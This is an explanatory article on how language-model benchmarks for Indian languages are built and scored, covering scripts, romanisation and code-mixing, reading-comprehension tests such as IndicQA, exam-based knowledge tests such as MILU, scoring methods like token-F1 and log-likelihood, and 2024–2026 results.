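# Benchmarks for language models in Indian languages, and the move from knowledge and reading comprehension to generation and instruction following

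## Indian languages and what a language-model benchmark does

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Since 2020, researchers, companies and the Indian government have built dozens of benchmarks for the languages of India. The earlier ones mostly tested whether models could sort sentences into categories, find an answer in a passage or pick an option in an exam question. Newer ones also require summaries, paragraphs that keep to stated limits, and replies that a native speaker would like. Both how far the field has moved and how well the scores measure a model's general ability depend a good deal on the languages and on how each test works.

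### The languages and their scripts

India's constitution lists 22 languages in its Eighth Schedule, usually called the "scheduled languages". The list had 14 languages in 1950 and reached 22 with a 2003 amendment. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Languages in the Eighth Schedule* (2004) names them in reply to a member of parliament who wanted Bhojpuri added, which is still not on the list. In July 2026 the upper house of parliament introduced live AI interpretation in nine languages, and its secretariat plans to extend the service to all 22, according to IANS's *Manipuri language to be included in Sansad Bhashini for real-time translation* (2026).

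| Family | Scheduled languages | Official scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-Aryan | Assamese, Bengali, Dogri, Gujarati, Hindi, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Sindhi, Urdu | Bengali–Assamese, Devanagari, Gujarati, Gurmukhi, Odia, Perso-Arabic |
| Dravidian | Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | A separate script for each |
| Sino-Tibetan | Bodo, Manipuri | Devanagari for Bodo, Meitei Mayek for Manipuri |
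| Austroasiatic | Santali | Ol Chiki |

An Indian language's family does not determine its script. Hindi and Urdu are similar in speech but use different scripts, while Bodo is written in Devanagari, like Hindi, but belongs to a different family. The number of speakers also varies widely. The 2011 census counted 528 million speakers of Hindi and about 20,000 of Sanskrit.

Benchmark makers often include languages outside the schedule. *IndicGenBench* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 languages, among them Bhojpuri, Awadhi, Tibetan and Pashto. "Indic languages" is the common shorthand for the languages of India and its neighbours that the tests cover, whatever their family.

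### How little text there is

Language models learn from text, and there isn't much of it online in Indic languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, which the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian laboratory AI4Bharat published in October 2026, compares two open collections of web training text. FineWeb holds over 14 trillion English words, while FineWeb2, its multilingual counterpart, yields 11.17 billion Hindi words. That is more than 1,200 English words for every Hindi one, and Hindi has the most text of any Indian language.

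A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training models. Singh and colleagues sort their 29 languages into three groups by the amount of web text, with nine in "higher", seven in "medium" and thirteen in "low". "Higher" is relative, since that group includes Hindi. A language with many speakers can still have little text. Maithili, with 13.6 million speakers in the 2011 census, is in the low group, while Sanskrit, with far fewer, is in the medium one.

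The shortage also affects people who write tests, because many of the smaller languages have no clean body of text, such as a good-sized Wikipedia, to draw questions from. Singh and colleagues give this as one reason they paid translators to extend existing English datasets instead of building new ones.

### Three habits of the languages that complicate testing

Indic languages are highly inflectional, meaning that one root takes many forms (*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, 2026). Tamil and the other Dravidian languages do this most, adding several endings to a single root. For example, the Tamil word *vīṭukaḷukku*, "for the houses", joins the word for house, a plural ending and a case ending (Raja, *VerChol*, 2026). By Raja's count, the Tamil Wikipedia has about 30.5 million running words and 1.85 million distinct word forms, three-fifths of which occur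 only once. Some of these will be names and borrowed terms, but Tamil still has many rare word forms.

Word endings can cause scoring errors when a program compares the model's words with the expected ones. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages that includes Tamil, gives an example. A question asked who built the Ram Jhula bridge. The expected answer was "by the Indian government", with "by" expressed in Tamil as an ending on the noun. GPT-4 answered "the Indian government", which is arguably the better reply, but the scoring program counted the noun as wrong.

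Speakers also mix their languages with English, and the mixture of Hindi and English is called Hinglish. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) give the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"), which uses the English noun "loan" in a Hindi sentence. To measure the effect of mixing, they converted 700 English items into mixtures with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels of mixing, all in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, fell from 68.7% correct in English to 61.2% at the heaviest level. Not all of this drop should be attributed to mixing, because the procedure replaces English words with Indic ones, so the heaviest level also contains the least English. The Latin spelling of the Indic words may also account for part of the drop.

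Many people write Indian languages in Latin letters, a practice known as romanisation. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages from mothers, pregnant women and carers to an Indian maternal-health organisation. In this sample, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, but Kannada and Marathi writers usually used their own scripts. People romanise by ear, so spellings vary. In one message about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", the writer spells the Hindi word for "what" as both "kya" and "ky".

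When models sorted these messages by urgency, the stronger ones scored one to eight points lower on romanised text than on native script. To test whether this was because people who romanise write vaguer messages, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o render 453 health questions in both kinds of script, keeping the content the same. The models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanised versions. Romanised text also takes more tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that text in eight languages needed about 1.84 times as many tokens per word after mechanical conversion to Latin letters.

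Most benchmarks leave all this out. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) notes that IndicQA, a common reading comprehension test, contains no romanised text. A good score on such a test therefore reflects performance only on formal native script, which is not how many Hindi speakers type.

### Items, answers and chance

An item is one question or task, with any accompanying text. Many items come with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers regard as correct. The scoring rule compares the model's output with this answer, and the score is usually an average over all items. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a paragraph, the rule may instead rely on a program that checks some property of the text, or on a reader's judgement.

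A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing. For *MILU*, Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected about 79,000 questions in ten Indian languages and English, mostly from Indian competitive examinations. They discarded questions with more than four options, so blind guessing should get roughly a quarter right. GPT-4o, the best model in their comparison, averaged 74.7%. The small model Llama-3.2-1B averaged 26.4%, close to the chance level, and so showed almost no knowledge of the material.

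Guessing also inflates scores in the middle of the scale. A model that can answer a fifth of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest would score 40% (20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%). The same model would score about 20% if it had to supply the answers itself. Percentage scores from different kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

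Developers train a language model in stages. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests as an assistant, and it is the kind people use in chatbots.

Multiple-choice tests can work for both base and instruction-tuned models. The tester can check which option a base model assigns the highest probability, without needing it to reply, and can put a few solved examples before the question to establish the pattern. In Verma and colleagues' results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma-2-2B scored almost the same, at 31.4% and 31.9%.

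When a model has to produce the answer itself, a low score can reflect a failure to answer in the expected manner as much as a failure to understand. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma-7B on questions about passages in Indic languages and scored the replies by their overlap with the reference answers. The base version got 0.5 out of 100 and the instruction-tuned version got 35.3. But the base version probably had some understanding of these languages, since it did better than the tuned version at translating into them from English, with 32.1 against 18.6. Anyone comparing models therefore has to say which version of each they used.

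### One question in five forms

Onam is the harvest festival of Kerala and, according to legend, marks the yearly return of King Mahabali. There are at least five ways to test what a model can do with this fact in Malayalam, the language of Kerala.

The simplest way to test a model is to ask a question, such as whose return the festival of Onam marks, and offer four names. The model can answer by recognising the right name, without writing any Malayalam. MILU uses this format, and its subjects include festivals.

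The tester can instead supply a short passage about Onam and ask the same question. The model then has to find the few words that answer it, which depends more on reading than on knowledge. Word endings cause trouble here too. Because the question begins with "whose", a natural reply is *Mahabaliyude*, "Mahabali's", and a program that searches for the bare name as a whole word will miss it.

Without options or a passage, the model has to recall the name and write it out. Scoring is also harder, because "Maveli", the king's popular name, is just as correct.

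To test whether a model can write connected text within set limits, a tester might ask for two paragraphs about Onam that use the word "Mahabali" at least three times and never mention Vamana, the god who banished him. These limits are verifiable instructions, meaning that a program can check them. The program checks only the limits, so a text full of false statements can pass. Some verifiable instructions written for English don't work in Indian languages. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so "answer in capitals" is meaningless, and Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *IndicIFEval* that beginning with a given word is often unnatural or grammatically impossible because Indic word order differs from that of English.

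Finally, a benchmark can have two models each explain Onam to a visitor and ask a reader who speaks Malayalam to pick the better explanation. This tests whatever the reader values, including accuracy, tone and natural phrasing, and the result is a preference between two models rather than a percentage correct. Readers notice differences that programs miss. Sharma and colleagues had native speakers mark replies in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada out of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, while an automatic measure of similarity in meaning put the two models 0.004 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1. However, the readers saw only 72 replies from four models. The replies were picked partly because they looked troublesome, and each language had only one reader, so I would not rely on the exact gap between the readers' marks.

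### Who builds the tests

AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, built IndicIFEval and, with IBM, MILU. Google Research India built IndicGenBench. Microsoft Research India ran PARIKSHA, a comparison of Indic models for which Verma and colleagues report that people gave more than 90,000 preferences. BharatGen is a government-funded programme that trains Indian models. Its first model, described in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), was trained only on Hindi and English. NVIDIA works with AI4Bharat on training data and on a collection of tests, the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite. In 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a set of questions about Indian culture.

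Several of these organisations train models as well as test them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that IndicParam isn't a fully independent test of BharatGen's PARAM-2 model, because some of IndicParam's authors work at BharatGen. The paper also finds no Indic benchmark that the major Indian developers all use as a standard. Sarvam AI reports results for its largest model on IndiVibe, a human-preference test. Krutrim reports BharatBench results for Krutrim-2, and BharatGen reports PARAM-2's results on a test of cultural knowledge and on Indic versions of several English benchmarks. These published scores therefore can't show which of the three models is best.

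## Understanding a text: classification and reading comprehension

In the early Indian-language suites, "language understanding" meant only putting the right label on a text or finding the answer to a question in an accompanying passage. For instance, a model had to decide whether a product review was favourable, or which of four headlines belonged to an article. Such tasks mostly require neither wide knowledge nor fluent writing. This suited the models of the time, such as Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, which don't write replies. They turn a text into a long list of numbers, and researchers then train a small classifier to convert those numbers into a label.

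### IndicGLUE

*IndicNLPSuite* (Kakwani, Kunchukuttan and colleagues, 2020) introduced IndicGLUE, a counterpart to the English benchmark GLUE, with 11 tasks covering 11 languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Only four of the tasks exist in all 11 languages. The paper's introduction lists ten tasks, apparently because it counts two reasoning tasks as one.

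Labelling text by hand in so many languages is expensive, so Kakwani and colleagues took the labels for their largest datasets from the structure of websites. A news article's web address often contains its topic, such as sports or business. For headline prediction, they combined each article's headline with three from other articles that mention many of the same people and places, producing 880,311 items. In another task, they hid a name in a Wikipedia passage and offered four names of the same type from the same article as possible answers.

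IndicNLPSuite compares mBERT, XLM-R and two sizes of its own model, IndicBERT, each trained separately for each task and language. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. The larger IndicBERT picked the right headline 95.9% of the time and XLM-R 95.5%, which left later models little room to improve. When the models had to choose a hidden name from four options, the best average was 41.9% and XLM-R got 28.0%, while random guessing would get 25%.

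One task pairs a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun with a version that replaces the pronoun with a possible referent, and the model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first. Three models were tested in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, and eight of the nine scores were exactly 56.34%, probably because the models had learned to give the same answer to every item.

### IndicXTREME

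*Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022) then introduced IndicXTREME, which has nine tasks and covers 20 languages, though no task covers all 20. It has 105 test sets, each for one task in one language, and 52 of them were new.

IndicXTREME has no training sets. Models learn nearly every task from English examples and are then tested in Indian languages, so a score also reflects how well the training carries over. The table gives the best average that any model reached. The score is F1, a measure of overlap with the expected words, for tasks where the model marks words in a text, and the percentage correct for all others.

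| Test | What the model does | Languages | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSentiment | Labels a product review as positive or negative | 13 | 88.3 |
| MASSIVE (intent) | Identifies what a user wants from a voice assistant | 7 | 80.7 |
| IndicXNLI | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | 12 | 74.3 |
| Naamapadam | Marks the names in a sentence | 9 | 74.3 (F1) |
| FLORES | Finds the translation of a sentence | 18 | 71.2 |
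| IndicCOPA | Picks the likelier of two causes or effects | 18 | 64.2 |
| IndicXParaphrase | Decides whether two sentences mean the same | 10 | 60.8 |
| MASSIVE (slots) | Marks details in a request to a voice assistant | 7 | 57.3 (F1) |
| IndicQA | Marks the answer to a question in a passage | 11 | 49.7 (F1) |

Versions of IndicBERT v2, the new model in the same paper, scored highest on seven tasks. MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages, scored highest on recognising names and paraphrases. Guessing would get 50% on IndicCOPA and IndicXParaphrase, so some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The figures are also averages, and scores varied widely between languages. On IndicCOPA, one version of IndicBERT v2 scored 63.7% in Hindi but 47.2% in Santali, which is no better than guessing. The text that Doddapaneni and colleagues had collected for training contained 6.1 billion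 tokens of Hindi and 4 million of Santali.

### Extractive and abstractive answers

In an extractive test, the right answer is a run of words in the passage, and the model has to find it. In an abstractive test, the passage still contains the information but the model phrases the answer itself.

IndicQA is an extractive benchmark with 18,579 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs about Indian history, monuments, festivals and similar subjects. People who write such questions tend to reuse the wording of the passage, which lets a model find the answer by matching words. To prevent this, Doddapaneni and colleagues showed the writers an English machine translation of each paragraph and had them write the questions in the Indian language. A different annotator then marked each answer in the original paragraph, using at most five consecutive words. This annotator saw the paragraph without its last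 few sentences, which left about 29% of the questions unanswerable.

*INDIC QA BENCHMARK* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines IndicQA with nine other sources into a much larger collection. It covers the same 11 languages as IndicGLUE. Seven of the ten sources, including IndicGenBench's XQuAD-IN and XorQA-IN, are extractive, and three are abstractive. The largest source, MS MARCO, consists of real search queries and supplies 35,735 of the 56,435 Hindi questions.

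Most of the material began in English. Singh, Kumar and colleagues machine-translated it into Hindi and then from Hindi into the other languages, because they found that this worked better than translating directly from English. They then translated the items back and discarded any that scored below 50 against the original on chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. For one of the abstractive sources, Google's Gemini model wrote questions and answers about Hindi passages from news articles, storybooks, Wikipedia and exam papers. Annotators checked a sample.

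### Scoring by shared words

The usual score for extractive answers is token-F1, which comes from the English reading test *SQuAD* (2016). A token here is simply a word. The scoring program ignores punctuation and English articles, counts the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, and calculates three quantities, which *BOS Summary* (2026) writes out as follows:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer
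- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Rajiv Gandhi" and the model answers "Rajiv Ratna Gandhi", his full name. Both reference words appear, so recall is 1. Only two of the model's three words match, so precision is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. A test's overall score is the average F1 over all questions, usually multiplied by 100. On SQuAD, one person's answers scored only 86.8 against other people's, mostly because people differed over which inessential words to include.

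A model that replies in a full sentence loses much more. "The prime minister in 1986 was Rajiv Gandhi" is correct, but after the program drops "the", only two of the remaining seven words match, and F1 falls to 0.44. A wrong answer can score higher. In an example from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), the answer "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 for a composer born on 2 June 1943.

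Word endings also lower scores, as in the Tamil question about the Ram Jhula bridge. If the reference answer is "Rajiv Gandhi" and a model answers "by Rajiv Gandhi" in Hindi ("Rajiv Gandhi dwara"), the answer scores 0.8 because "by" is a separate word. In Tamil, "by" is an ending on the name ("Rajiv Gandhiyaal"), so only "Rajiv" matches and the answer scores 0.5. With "Gandhi" alone as the reference, "by Gandhi" would score 0.67 in Hindi and zero in Tamil. Token-F1 scores are therefore not strictly comparable between the two languages. *HeQ* (2025) makes a similar objection to using the measure for Hebrew. *BHASA* suggests reducing words to their dictionary forms before comparing them, which would remove this penalty.

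Measures that try to compare meaning can score incomplete answers too highly. In *Question answering using deep learning in low resource Indian language Marathi* (2023), an answer that replaces one word in four with a near-synonym gets an F1 of 0.75, but 0.91 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. An answer that leaves out half the words still gets 0.88 on BERTScore.

### Scores by language, and the route through English

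Models are generally trained on far more English than Odia or Assamese, so they may do better working in English. In the approach Singh, Kumar and colleagues call translate-test, a program translates the passage and question into English, the model answers in English, and the program translates the answer back. The table shows results for Gemma-2, an open Google model that was the best of the base models they tested. The scores are average token-F1 on the extractive questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.

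| Language | Directly | Through English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Punjabi | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| Marathi | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Gujarati | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| Tamil | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Malayalam | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| Bengali | 38.3 | 35.1 |
| Kannada | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Telugu | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Assamese | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Odia | 28.8 | 36.4 |

Odia had the lowest direct score and gained the most from translation, while Hindi, Marathi and Bengali did slightly worse with it. Singh, Kumar and colleagues conclude that translation helps with low-resource languages because the model can then reason in a language that is common in its training data.

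That seems right for Gemma-2, but it doesn't hold for every model. The original Gemma did better when tested directly in nine of the 11 languages. It also scored 27.1 in English and 34.4 in Hindi, so going through English could hardly have helped. Meta's Llama-3 likewise scored lower in English than in Hindi. Neither model is likely to be better at reading Hindi than English, and the phrasing of their answers may explain some of the difference.

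The comparison may also overstate the benefit of translation. IndicTrans2, which translated the questions into English, had also produced much of the Indian-language text, and the chrF filter had removed items that IndicTrans2 translated badly. Translation might help less with passages by Odia writers. On the other hand, translating a correct answer back can change its wording and lower its score.

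The abstractive results are weak evidence about differences between languages. Singh, Kumar and colleagues scored these answers with ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, and Gemma-2 got 12.3 in Hindi and 11.7 in Odia. On the extractive questions, its scores in the two languages were almost 16 points apart. ROUGE-L probably failed to capture a real difference in how well the model reads them.

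### Reading tests for assistants

Researchers still build extractive tests, such as *IndicSQuAD* (2025), but the models tested are now mostly assistants, which tend to answer in sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) measured how much this matters in English. People judged 1,200 answers from four instruction-tuned models and accepted 961. The accepted answers averaged 0.85 on recall but only 0.45 on F1. The paper recommends recall because it doesn't penalise extra words, but a model that recited the entire passage would get full recall on every extractive question.

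The same effect probably distorts the Indian-language results. In Bengali, instruction tuning lowered the original Gemma's extractive score from 21.2 to 13.0 but raised its abstractive score from 6.5 to 11.7. Singh, Kumar and colleagues argue that tuning on mostly non-Indic data damages a model's grasp of Indian languages. But a change in how the model phrases answers explains the Bengali scores better, because losing some of its Bengali should have lowered both. In Hindi both scores fell, so some forgetting may have occurred there.

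*Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. Its ChatRAG-Hi test uses F1 to score answers to conversational questions about supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's far smaller Gemma-2-2b both scored 29.9. On school mathematics problems in Hindi, they scored 93.4% and 27.0% respectively. The two models therefore probably do not read Hindi equally well, despite their equal ChatRAG-Hi scores.

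With better scoring, a passage test would still be useful because it separates reading from knowledge. The passage supplies the needed fact, so a model that answers wrongly can't have failed for lack of it. The task also resembles what assistants do when they answer from search results or a company's documents. The separation isn't perfect, because a model may have been trained on the material. Singh, Kumar and colleagues suspect this of Bloomz, an instruction-tuned model that averaged 46.4 on the extractive questions, while its base version averaged about 16.

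The main objection to extractive questions is that a model can often copy the answer without understanding much. Suppose a passage states that Rajaraja I built the great temple at Thanjavur, and the question is who built it. A model only has to find the sentence that mentions the temple and return the one personal name in it. Doddapaneni and colleagues collected their questions in a way that makes this matching harder, but place names and dates will often still be the same in the question and the passage. Their unanswerable questions are a better check, since a model that always returns the nearest name will get them wrong. A good extractive score is therefore solid evidence that a model can locate information in a language, but weaker evidence that it understands the text.

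Tests of implied meaning require more than this. *VakyArth* (2026) examines pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context, in languages including Hindi and Tamil. Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, scored 0.86 out of 1 when it chose an interpretation from a list, but only 0.43 when it had to judge what follows from a sentence. Scores were lower on the second task for all 20 combinations of model and language. *VakyArth* compares this gap to the difference between recognising language and producing it. But inference tasks of this kind normally require only a label, so the low scores suggest that current models have trouble with meaning that isn't stated in the text, even when they don't have to write anything.

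## Knowing facts: tests drawn from Indian examinations

Unlike a reading test, a knowledge test includes no passage, so the model needs to have learned the answer in training. Many of the largest knowledge tests in Indian languages take their questions from real school, university or civil-service examinations.

Exams are a good source of benchmark questions because boards and recruitment agencies set them in many languages, and each question has an official answer. Exam preparation websites publish past papers, usually sorted by subject and language. State exams also cover the state's own history, festivals, arts and laws in its official language.

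Verma and colleagues compare questions from MILU with similar ones from MMLU, a widely used English knowledge test. One MMLU question is about the principle the US Supreme Court established in Marbury v. Madison, while the similar MILU question is about a Maharashtra government decision of November 2001 that had far-reaching effects on education. In another pair, the MMLU question involves a guitar string and the MILU question a sitar. A Marathi translation of MMLU would therefore still test knowledge that is often specific to the United States.

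### Building MILU

Verma and colleagues collected more than 150,000 questions from over 1,500 Indian examinations by scraping websites that publish past papers. The collection includes 2010 to 2023 papers from the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants, and papers from railway recruitment boards and the Punjab Police. The team removed duplicates, questions in the wrong language, and questions that relied on a picture or a reading passage.

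Only about 45% of MILU's questions had an accurate topic label. For the rest, a program translated the question into English and GPT-4o-mini proposed a topic. This produced about 20,000 overlapping labels, which the team grouped into 41 subjects in eight domains, first with software and then by hand. MILU's results by domain therefore depend partly on GPT-4o-mini's labels.

Verma and colleagues wanted at least 100 questions for each subject in each language. Where there were fewer, they had GPT-4o translate English questions from the same Indian exams. They also set a maximum of 500. The finished test has 79,617 questions, and a quarter of them (19,915) are translations.

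### Log-likelihood scoring

Because a base model may not answer a question, Verma and colleagues didn't ask the open models to write anything. They used log-likelihood scoring, which takes as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability. It works as follows:

1. The program gives the model the question, usually after a few solved examples.
2. It adds the first option and reads off the probability that the model assigned to each token of that option, given all the text before it.
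3. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. For a question *x* and an option *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the total is log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + …
4. It does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest total. The model gets the mark if this option matches the answer key.

One MILU question asks which waves FASTag, the electronic tag used to pay road tolls in India, uses. Suppose a model gives "radio" a probability of 0.30 and then "waves" a probability of 0.90. The probability of "radio waves" is 0.27, and its natural logarithm is −1.31. If "sound" gets 0.10 and "waves" again gets 0.90, the log probability of "sound waves" is −2.41. The model gets the mark if the remaining options also score below −1.31, even though it gave 73% probability to continuations other than the right answer.

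This method takes little compute and leaves no doubt about which option the model chose. But each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Testers can avoid this by scoring only the letters A to D, or by dividing the total by the option's length.

Log-likelihood scoring needs probabilities that the companies behind closed models such as GPT-4o don't supply. Verma and colleagues asked these models to write their answers in a fixed format, without solved examples. Most of the open models' published scores come from log-likelihood scoring with five solved examples, so comparisons between open and closed models are only approximate.

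### The 2024 results

GPT-4o did best, with an average of 74.7%, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.7%. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was the best open model at 64.4%. The table shows the scores of the best closed and best open models by language, and the share of questions that GPT-4o translated from English.

| Language | Questions | Translated (%) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,536 | – | 81.8 | 74.6 |
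| Hindi | 14,837 | 1 | 78.6 | 67.0 |
| Bengali | 6,638 | 24 | 77.6 | 67.4 |
| Kannada | 6,234 | 24 | 76.9 | 68.4 |
| Gujarati | 4,827 | 57 | 74.6 | 62.4 |
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 83 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| Marathi | 6,924 | 18 | 73.4 | 62.2 |
| Malayalam | 4,321 | 78 | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Telugu | 7,304 | 18 | 72.5 | 60.6 |
| Tamil | 6,372 | 24 | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| Odia | 4,525 | 69 | 70.1 | 57.5 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that models do better in languages with more text, and worse in languages that build long words from many endings, such as Tamil and Telugu. The first conclusion generally holds, but the second is doubtful because Kannada builds words the same way and was Llama-3.1-70B's best Indian language. The questions also largely differ between languages, so a gap between Kannada and Tamil may just mean that the Tamil questions were harder.

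More than four-fifths of the Punjabi questions were translated from English. These still come from Indian exams, but they probably cover little of Punjab's own history or festivals. Almost none of the Hindi questions are translated.

The open models scored lower in arts and humanities, social sciences, and law and governance than in science and engineering. Verma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of text about Indian culture in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the arts questions may also be harder for people. Results from human candidates would help settle this.

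The study also tested 16 models, each adapted by developers to a single Indian language, mostly from Meta's older Llama-2-7B. Fifteen scored between 22.9% and 32.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A Hindi model, AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ, scored 40.1%. Adaptation hardly changed the Llama-2 models' scores, and Verma and colleagues suspect that the developers used too little text and updated too small a part of each model.

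### Knowledge and reading together

More training text helps. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat continued training a base model that scored 47.1% on MILU. Its score rose to about 62% with 45 billion tokens of ordinary Indian-language web text, and to 60.8% with the same amount of machine-translated text.

The gains are surprising if MILU measures knowledge of India, because text translated from English probably contains little about Maharashtra's education policy. More likely, the model became better at reading Indian languages and could then use facts it had already learned in English. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran each setting only once, but chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain gains this large.

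Their Malayalam results are similar. A model trained on Malayalam in its own script scored 64.0% on the Malayalam part of MILU and 47.0% when the same questions were written in Latin letters. A model can therefore get a MILU question wrong because it hasn't learned the fact or because it can't process the question well enough to use what it has learned.

### Correcting for guessing

If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Solving for *k* gives:

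*k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions means subtracting 25 from the percentage score and dividing by 0.75. GPT-4o's 74.7% becomes about 66%, and the 30.25% average of Sarvam-1, a small Indian model, becomes 7%. The correction increases the ratio of GPT-4o's score to Sarvam-1's from about two and a half to more than nine.

Some of the exams already work this way. The Union Public Service Commission deducts a third of a question's marks for a wrong answer in its preliminary examination. With four options, this gives the same result as the formula if the candidate answers every question.

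The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or picks at random from all the options, which is often untrue. A model that can rule out two options on every question and picks at random between the other two would score 50%, or 33% after correction, without being able to identify any answer outright. A tempting wrong option has the opposite effect and can push a score below chance. The corrected score is therefore only a rough estimate of a model's knowledge.

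### Scores in 2026

Open models now do much better than GPT-4o did in 2024. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten of them, without giving them solved examples, on MILU-1.5, a cleaned version of the test. The last column of the table shows scores after the correction for guessing.

| Model | MILU-1.5 (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 90.1 | 87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.6 | 84 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 87.2 | 83 |
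| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 85.6 | 81 |
| Sarvam-105B | 84.4 | 79 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 82.5 | 77 |
| Gnani-evon-v3.3-30B | 80.0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.7 | 72 |
| Sarvam-30B | 74.7 | 66 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 68.8 | 58 |

Cleaning the test explains little of the improvement, since it raised the scores of the three models tested on both versions by only 1.4 to 1.6 points. Differences in procedure can affect scores more. Sarvam AI's *sarvam 30b* model card gives Sarvam-30B 76.8% on MILU, about two points above NVIDIA's figure, even though NVIDIA used the cleaned test, which should be slightly easier. A gap of two or three points between MILU scores from different organisations therefore means little.

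MILU is close to saturation at the top, where the best three models are within three points of each other. It still separates weaker models, with a 21-point spread across the table. The strongest closed models aren't in this comparison and would probably score even higher. Something similar has already happened to MMLU. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain found that none of the four leading global models they surveyed had a published MMLU score, while Sarvam-105B's developer reported 90.6%. MILU may soon be useful mainly for comparing small models and for checking a model during training.

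### Why chat tuning lowered the score

In the 2024 results, instruction-tuned models usually did worse than their base models. Gemma-2-9B averaged 52.1% and its tuned version 42.6%, both with five solved examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.7% to 35.0%. This is puzzling, because instruction tuning shouldn't erase so much knowledge.

Verma and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of task, since developers tune these models for conversation and a list of solved exam questions doesn't resemble one. Base models improved steadily as the number of solved examples rose from zero to five, but tuned models stayed level or got worse. Most tuned models also lost points in English, which suggests that the Indian languages weren't the main cause.

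The scores by language fit this explanation better for Llama than for Gemma. Tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 13.4 points in English but by only 2.7 on average in the Indian languages. It lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by 6.2 points in English and 9.8 in the Indian languages, so it may have done some real damage there.

*BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) also used log-likelihood scoring for open models but gave them no solved examples. Gemma-2-9B's average score still fell after tuning, from 48.1% to 40.2%, so the examples can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 36.0% to 39.7%.

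Part of the drop probably comes from the scoring method. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared two ways of grading chat models on the English MMLU. The first took the option letter with the highest probability of being the reply's first token, and the second took the answer the model wrote. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of the questions, and the model scored 34.9% by the first and 41.0% by the second. When a chat model begins its reply with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", first-token probabilities are a poor guide to its choice. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less when the researchers altered the prompt, and it warns against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

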